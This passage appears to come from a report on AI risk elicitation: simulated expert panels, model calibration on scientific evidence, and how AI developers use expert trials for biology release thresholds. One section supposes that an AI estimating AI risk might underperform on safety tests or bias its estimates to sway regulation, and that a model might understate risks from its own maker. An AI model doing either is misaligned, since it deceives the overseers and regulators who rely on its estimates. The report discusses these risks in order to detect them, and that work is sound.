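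If the errors of five simulated experts have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their estimates reduces the typical error by only 4 percent, and averaging a thousand would reduce it by 5 percent. The close agreement of a simulated panel after two rounds is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain the answer is. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the spread in the first round and at the differences between models.

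Using models from several companies should help. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into groups of three. In all four studies, the answers the groups reached by discussion were more accurate than their members' combined first answers. But organisers shouldn't treat consensus as a sign of accuracy. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) gave groups of AI agents the same starting answers as 100 groups of people working on a logic puzzle. The AI groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and their agreement did not indicate whether they were right.

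### Can models judge scientific evidence?

An expert panel has to weigh experimental results, and two tests from autumn 2026 bear on how well models do this. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built 96,000 cases from published data on cancer drugs, gene editing and human genetics. In each case, a model reads a hypothesis, for example that a certain drug makes a gene less active in a type of cancer cell. It then reads up to 16 related results and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true.

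In a test where half the hypotheses were true, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four. But their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50 percent, mostly because their probabilities were too low. Low starting probabilities may be sensible in ordinary research, where many ideas fail. Telling the models to start from 50 percent improved their calibration only modestly and made them worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones. The models also changed their probabilities by more than each new result justified, which could be what happened with GPT-5.1 and the ice sheets.

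Training can correct much of this. Igoe and colleagues trained a smaller open model to minimise its forecasting error, and the best version had a Brier score of 0.18. When they trained it on two of the fields and tested it on the third, it remained well calibrated but lost much of its ability to pick out the true hypotheses. Seed questions could probably correct a model's probabilities in the same way, but they can't supply field knowledge that the model lacks.

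### Can models predict a trial?

The second test concerns drug trials. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) asked models to predict the difference in outcome between patients who received a treatment and those in the comparison group. Claude Sonnet 5's predictions had 57 percent less squared error than a forecast that always gives the average effect. When Koyun hid the treatment's name and description, the reduction was still 46 percent. A model can therefore make much of this improvement without being told the treatment, by using the disease, the kind of patient and the outcome that the trial measured.

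Telling the model which treatment was used reduced its remaining error by 20 percent (95% interval, 8 to 31 percent). For two weaker models the reduction was about 8 percent, which could be chance. The true benefit of knowing the treatment may be larger, because the rest of the description often reveals it. When the drug was hidden, a model could still name its class 45 percent of the time.

Leaked or memorised results could instead inflate the figure. It rose from 20 to 27 percent when the prompt included descriptions that the organisers had posted along with the trial's results. Koyun also examined 217 comparisons from trials that finished after the training cutoff of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. For these, knowing the treatment removed only 1 percent of the error, but the interval ran from −10 to 12 percent, so the test can't show whether memorisation had helped on the older trials.

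Predicting how people will behave in one particular trial seems harder still. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, used language models to simulate the participants in two trials that encouraged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19. In the part of the Swedish trial held out for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related studies predicted changes of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. After training on a fifth of the trial's own participants, the models predicted increases of 1.6 to 2.8 points, mostly reproducing the result from that group, where the payment had raised vaccination by only 1.6 points.

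GPT-4o's prediction of 4.2 points looked much better, but the researchers had published that figure for the whole trial, so the model may have remembered it. All of these models are fairly old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may do better. An organiser who wants to find out should test them on trials that have not yet reported results.

### Replacing experts or helping them

Without simulated experts, eight of SaferAI's scenarios would realistically have had no estimates. Using simulated experts as placeholders is reasonable if the organiser labels their estimates clearly and a specialist checks them, as one did for SaferAI. Letting them settle the number of attackers or the damage per attack would be much riskier, because human experts disagree most about those quantities and the choice of model can change the estimate severalfold. An organiser with only a few hours of an expert's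 time should use them on these two quantities.

Models are already useful for testing questions. The ransom question confused eight of ten simulated experts, and a trial run would have exposed the problem for a few dollars before any specialist saw the question. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with six security professionals. It also concluded that models could help researchers try out a survey, but that their answers were too uniform to replace the professionals'. The comparison was small and the models were old, though SaferAI found similar uniformity.

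A model can also search for evidence for the dossier, including failed experiments that a specialist might not remember. Someone should check what it finds against the original papers. During the elicitation, it can compare an expert's 50 estimates with their written reasons and point out where they conflict. The organiser should hold back the model's estimates until the experts have given their first answers, or the experts may anchor on them.

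### When AI estimates the risks of AI

Using AI to estimate the risks of AI raises another problem, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls "epistemic circularity". A model that underrates what AI can do may underperform on the planning part of a safety test and also give a low estimate of the harm, so the two mistakes would appear to confirm each other. A more capable model might recognise that its answers will affect how people regulate AI, and bias them accordingly. There is no sign that this explains SaferAI's low estimates, and Opus 4.1 gave high ones for the same scenario. But an organiser who can't check the answers would have trouble noticing such bias.

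*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also warns that officials may trust simulated experts less than human ones, even when both forecast equally well. Some of that distrust would be sensible when a company uses its own model to judge whether that model is safe to release, because the company chose and trained the expert and stands to profit from a low risk estimate.

A model has a conflict of interest when it assesses its own maker's AI. Using models from other companies would reduce this conflict, although they may share the same blind spots. An organiser could also ask each model the same question several times, changing only the name of the company whose AI is under assessment. If a model estimates less damage whenever the question names its own maker, the organiser should leave it off the panel.

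## How scientists' judgments enter AI release decisions

An AI company assessing the danger of its own model usually consults scientists as well as running automated tests. The scientists describe what an attacker would need, help set the level of performance that counts as dangerous, grade what people and models produce in trials, and advise whether the model has reached that level. The company then decides. At Anthropic, specialists write up the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision.

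The determination concerns thresholds, which describe abilities that call for stronger safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic had two for biology and chemistry. A model crossed the known-weapons threshold if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crossed the novel-weapons threshold if it could significantly help stronger groups, such as teams backed by experts, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

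### The trials of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic reported three exercises with human experts in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card describes how a developer tested a model. Everyone used a version of the model without safeguards.

| Exercise | Participants | Comparison | Result that would count as notable | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists probe the model and rate its help from 0 to 4 | More than a dozen, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers | A scale from a textbook (0) to a world-leading expert (4) | Known weapons: a median of 2. Novel weapons: a 4 from at least a third of them, and at least three people | Median of 2; two biologists gave 3 and nobody gave 4 |
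| Biologists write a virology protocol in 16 hours | 12 with doctoral-level training | 6 with the internet only, 10 with Claude Opus 4.6 | An average below 1.8 critical errors, out of a possible 18 | 4.3, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 |
| Biologists plan a catastrophic scenario in up to 16 hours | 10 with doctoral-level training | Results from earlier models | One plan that is credible and owes a great deal to the model | None |

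The specialists' ratings are fairly strong evidence that few people like them would rate the model on a par with a world-leading expert. If a third of such specialists would have given it a 4, the chance that none of 13 did so is about 0.5 percent. The ratings are a less reliable measure of how much the model helped. Several specialists found it most helpful on the subjects they knew least, and one pointed out that people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field.

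In the protocol trial, any critical error would ruin the whole procedure, so the danger comes from protocols that contain none. Anthropic's cut-off was an average of 1.8 critical errors out of a possible 18. If all 18 were equally likely and independent, about 15 percent of participants would write a protocol without any at that average, so the cut-off is less cautious than it looks. The actual average was 4.3, which under the same assumptions would mean fewer than 1 percent, and the best protocol had two critical errors.

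Comparisons between models are less reliable. Biologists who used Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial made 5.6 critical errors on average, fewer than those who used the newer Opus 4.6, but they had four days instead of three.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold, mainly because the model showed poor scientific judgment. The experts reported that it tended to propose complicated designs over simple ones, stated speculation as confidently as established fact, and elaborated on bad ideas instead of challenging them. The company found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the known-weapons threshold, but applied the safeguards for that threshold anyway, including filters that block dangerous requests as they come in.

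Anthropic published its cut-offs in the same document as the results, so readers have to trust that it set them before seeing the results. It could easily have published the cut-offs before the trials.

### Grading a plan and forecasting an attack

A virologist who grades a protocol can check each step against what has worked in laboratories. Someone who forecasts an attack must also judge whether a particular group could carry out those steps, how often it would have to start again, and whether anyone would notice. Anthropic warns that even a protocol with a perfect score would be hard to carry out. In the Active Site trial, only about one beginner in twenty finished the core laboratory tasks, with or without AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore cautions against directly comparing uplift measured in written tests with uplift measured in a laboratory.

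Anthropic's experts also rated the feasibility of plans, from 0 for critical gaps to 3 for a credible route that a motivated expert could follow without major changes. These scores aren't probabilities of success, so nobody can put them into a risk model. Graders could also estimate how many of 100 teams with specified training would succeed if they followed the protocol for six months in an ordinary laboratory. For a harmless virus, researchers could then test some of the protocols to find out which graders were well calibrated.

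### OpenAI's trial and its precautions

OpenAI published the results of a larger written trial with GPT-4 in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and compared those who had only the internet with those who also had GPT-4. Graders scored the answers out of 10. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but both differences could be due to chance. GPT-4 had already been on sale for ten months, so the trial could inform later tests but not the decision to release the model.

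OpenAI made its later decisions on weaker evidence. Its "High" threshold covers models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, recount that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met this threshold in 2025, but treated the model as High as a precaution. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

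A precaution like this makes the release decision less sensitive to experts' mistakes. If the company will apply the safeguards whether its virologists put the probability at 30 percent or 70 percent, it hardly matters which estimate is right. But the disagreement matters again at the next threshold, where the safeguards may be much more expensive or may mean not releasing the model at all. OpenAI presents its tests of GPT-5.5 as ruling out the higher level, "Critical", which includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Ruling out a level requires stronger evidence than applying safeguards as a precaution.

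The two companies also measure help against different baselines. OpenAI's threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with those available in 2023. The control groups in the trials used the internet as it was at the time. A virologist could therefore give three different answers about how much the same model helps, depending on the baseline.

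### The novel-weapons threshold from June to November

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold either, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It thought the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the threshold's wording in April. Anthropic had already acknowledged that this wording, read literally, described many existing models, and said it would probably revise the wording.

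Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold among the changes to company policy. A model now crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. Experts can probably judge this more consistently than the old threshold, because it corresponds to the top of their rating scale. The new wording no longer requires damage far beyond COVID-19, but replacing a world-leading specialist is much harder than giving significant help. Anthropic adopted it after its models had arguably met the old threshold. There may be good reasons for the timing, and the old wording was poor, but the company should show whether each new model would meet each threshold.

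The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, shows how much can depend on one person. Anthropic reports that two of three chemistry experts rated the model 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third rated it 0, no better than a textbook. The median is 3 and the mean is 2. The third chemist may have had higher standards, asked worse questions or noticed errors that the others missed. Each expert rated a scenario they had developed with the model, so the scores can't show which explanation is right. If all three had graded the same conversations, Anthropic could have separated differences between graders from differences between sessions.

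The biologists' median was 2 again. Anthropic also tested substitution more directly, using a beneficial task. Five biologists with doctoral-level training, each paired with an expert on language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercise concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

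This result seems to favour the view that the model can replace specialists, but five teams were too few to settle the matter. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, citing its weak ideas, poor strategic judgment and errors that only an expert would catch. The company still restricted access to the riskiest biology abilities, as it had for Mythos 5.

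For Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, participants worked on one task about bacteriophages and another about rare earths. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The participants had 16 hours, so the model made them perhaps seven or eight times as fast. But no report by then had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and writing unworkable plans faster would not help an attacker much.

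Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model, but they had not tried working without it. In the Active Site trial, participants without AI overestimated how much it would have helped them.

Anthropic again judged the model to be below the novel-weapons threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that the company doesn't explain what higher number would have changed its judgment, and doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The complaint is fair, since in April Anthropic had at least published a number, a third of experts giving the top rating. The model's release terms follow the same cautious pattern as before. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, the version with strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations have to apply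 for Mythos 5.2.

### Few graders and private evidence

Anthropic increasingly relies on experts because its models have outgrown many of its automated tests. Mythos Preview, for example, scored 57 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the average expert scores 22 percent. Experts can also notice things that a scoring guide leaves out, such as a model's tendency to agree with a bad premise. These are good reasons to give experts discretion and to publish more about how they used it. Neither the April nor the September system card reports how often two graders gave the same plan the same score.

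A precise-looking cut-off can mean very little when the groups are small. Anterola and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which ten biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as a control group of 11 without the model, just below a preset warning level of 2. The result would have reached 2 if one of the ten had scored higher by 15 percent of the group's average. Anthropic reported no confidence interval.

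The developer also chooses and pays for the experts, directly or through contractors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic hired participants through two staffing firms and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans. Graders who hope for more work might avoid awkward conclusions, but career biosecurity specialists may be inclined to see danger, so the direction of the bias isn't obvious. Graders have less opportunity to favour either side if they don't know which model, if any, a participant used. Even a flawed trial is better than none, and the same page lists no such trial for the six other developers it covers, though it evidently leaves out OpenAI's test of GPT-4.

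Companies have good reason to keep some details of their biology evaluations secret. A complete scoring guide for weapon plans would help someone write such a plan, and an attacker could use a list of the model's mistakes to see which answers to check. A company could still publish the number of graders, their fields, their individual scores and how closely they agreed.

Outside reviewers can privately examine material that a company does not publish. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research this way and expected the company to change its public report as a result. Anthropic disclosed no comparable outside review of the biology evidence for Mythos 5.1, although the decision based on that evidence depended much more on the opinions of a few people.

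### A common threshold

Anterola and colleagues want companies to adopt a common minimum threshold and a common way of measuring it, so that outsiders can compare the companies. Their best argument comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed an attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classed the model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so this result triggered no formal step, but the company did withhold the model from general release. The paper's proposed rule would have required both companies to add extra safeguards after a single complete attack within a set computing budget.

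The paper proposes no such rule for biology, because no single test is hard enough for current models, accepted across companies and broad enough to cover a whole attack. It argues that biological thresholds have to depend much more on elicitation than cyber thresholds do, because biology lacks a comparable record of real attacks. Elicitation can make experts' estimates clearer, but it can't provide the missing evidence from real attacks.

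The researchers want each panel to include biosecurity experts to judge what a test score means in practice, weapons experts to judge whether a threat is realistic, and people who work in biodefence to judge how well each barrier holds. They also call for a structured way of drawing out disagreement and for calibration training. The panel would estimate AI's effect on each stage of an attack separately, and a simulation would combine the estimates.

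A model would reach the shared threshold if the 90th percentile of the simulated increase in an attacker's chance of success exceeded a preset level, such as a doubling. For a doubling, this means at least a 10 percent chance that AI makes the attacker twice as likely to succeed. The increase would also have to come from the practical stages, because models already do very well on planning and general knowledge.

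The experts' calibration affects whether this rule triggers safeguards. Suppose two panels both have a median estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.3, but one panel's 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 2.4 and the other's from 1.0 to 1.7. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90th percentile is about 2.1 for the first panel and 1.6 for the second. Only the first panel, which is less certain, triggers the safeguards, so overconfident experts would delay safeguards even with the same median estimate. A company could also lower the 90th percentile by choosing experts who agree. An independent organiser should therefore choose the panel, and could use forecasts of laboratory trials to train and test the experts.

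Anterola and colleagues warn that the simulation, like any chain of probabilities, would understate the risk if it left out some of the routes an attacker could take through a stage. They don't claim to know how many routes there are, so that is another question to ask the panel.

### What laws and codes require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The code lists expert interviews and panels among the possible sources of evidence, but companies may give a verbal rating such as "moderate" instead of a number. Neither document requires companies to test whether their experts are calibrated.

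The law also covers much smaller disasters than company experts often consider. As Anterola and colleagues explain, California's law and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. When Anthropic's specialists tested Mythos Preview, their biological scenarios had to be significantly worse than COVID-19. An expert could reasonably think that a model adds almost nothing to the chance of such a pandemic but a good deal to the chance of an attack that kills 60 people. A company can find out whether its experts think this by asking the same panel for both probabilities.
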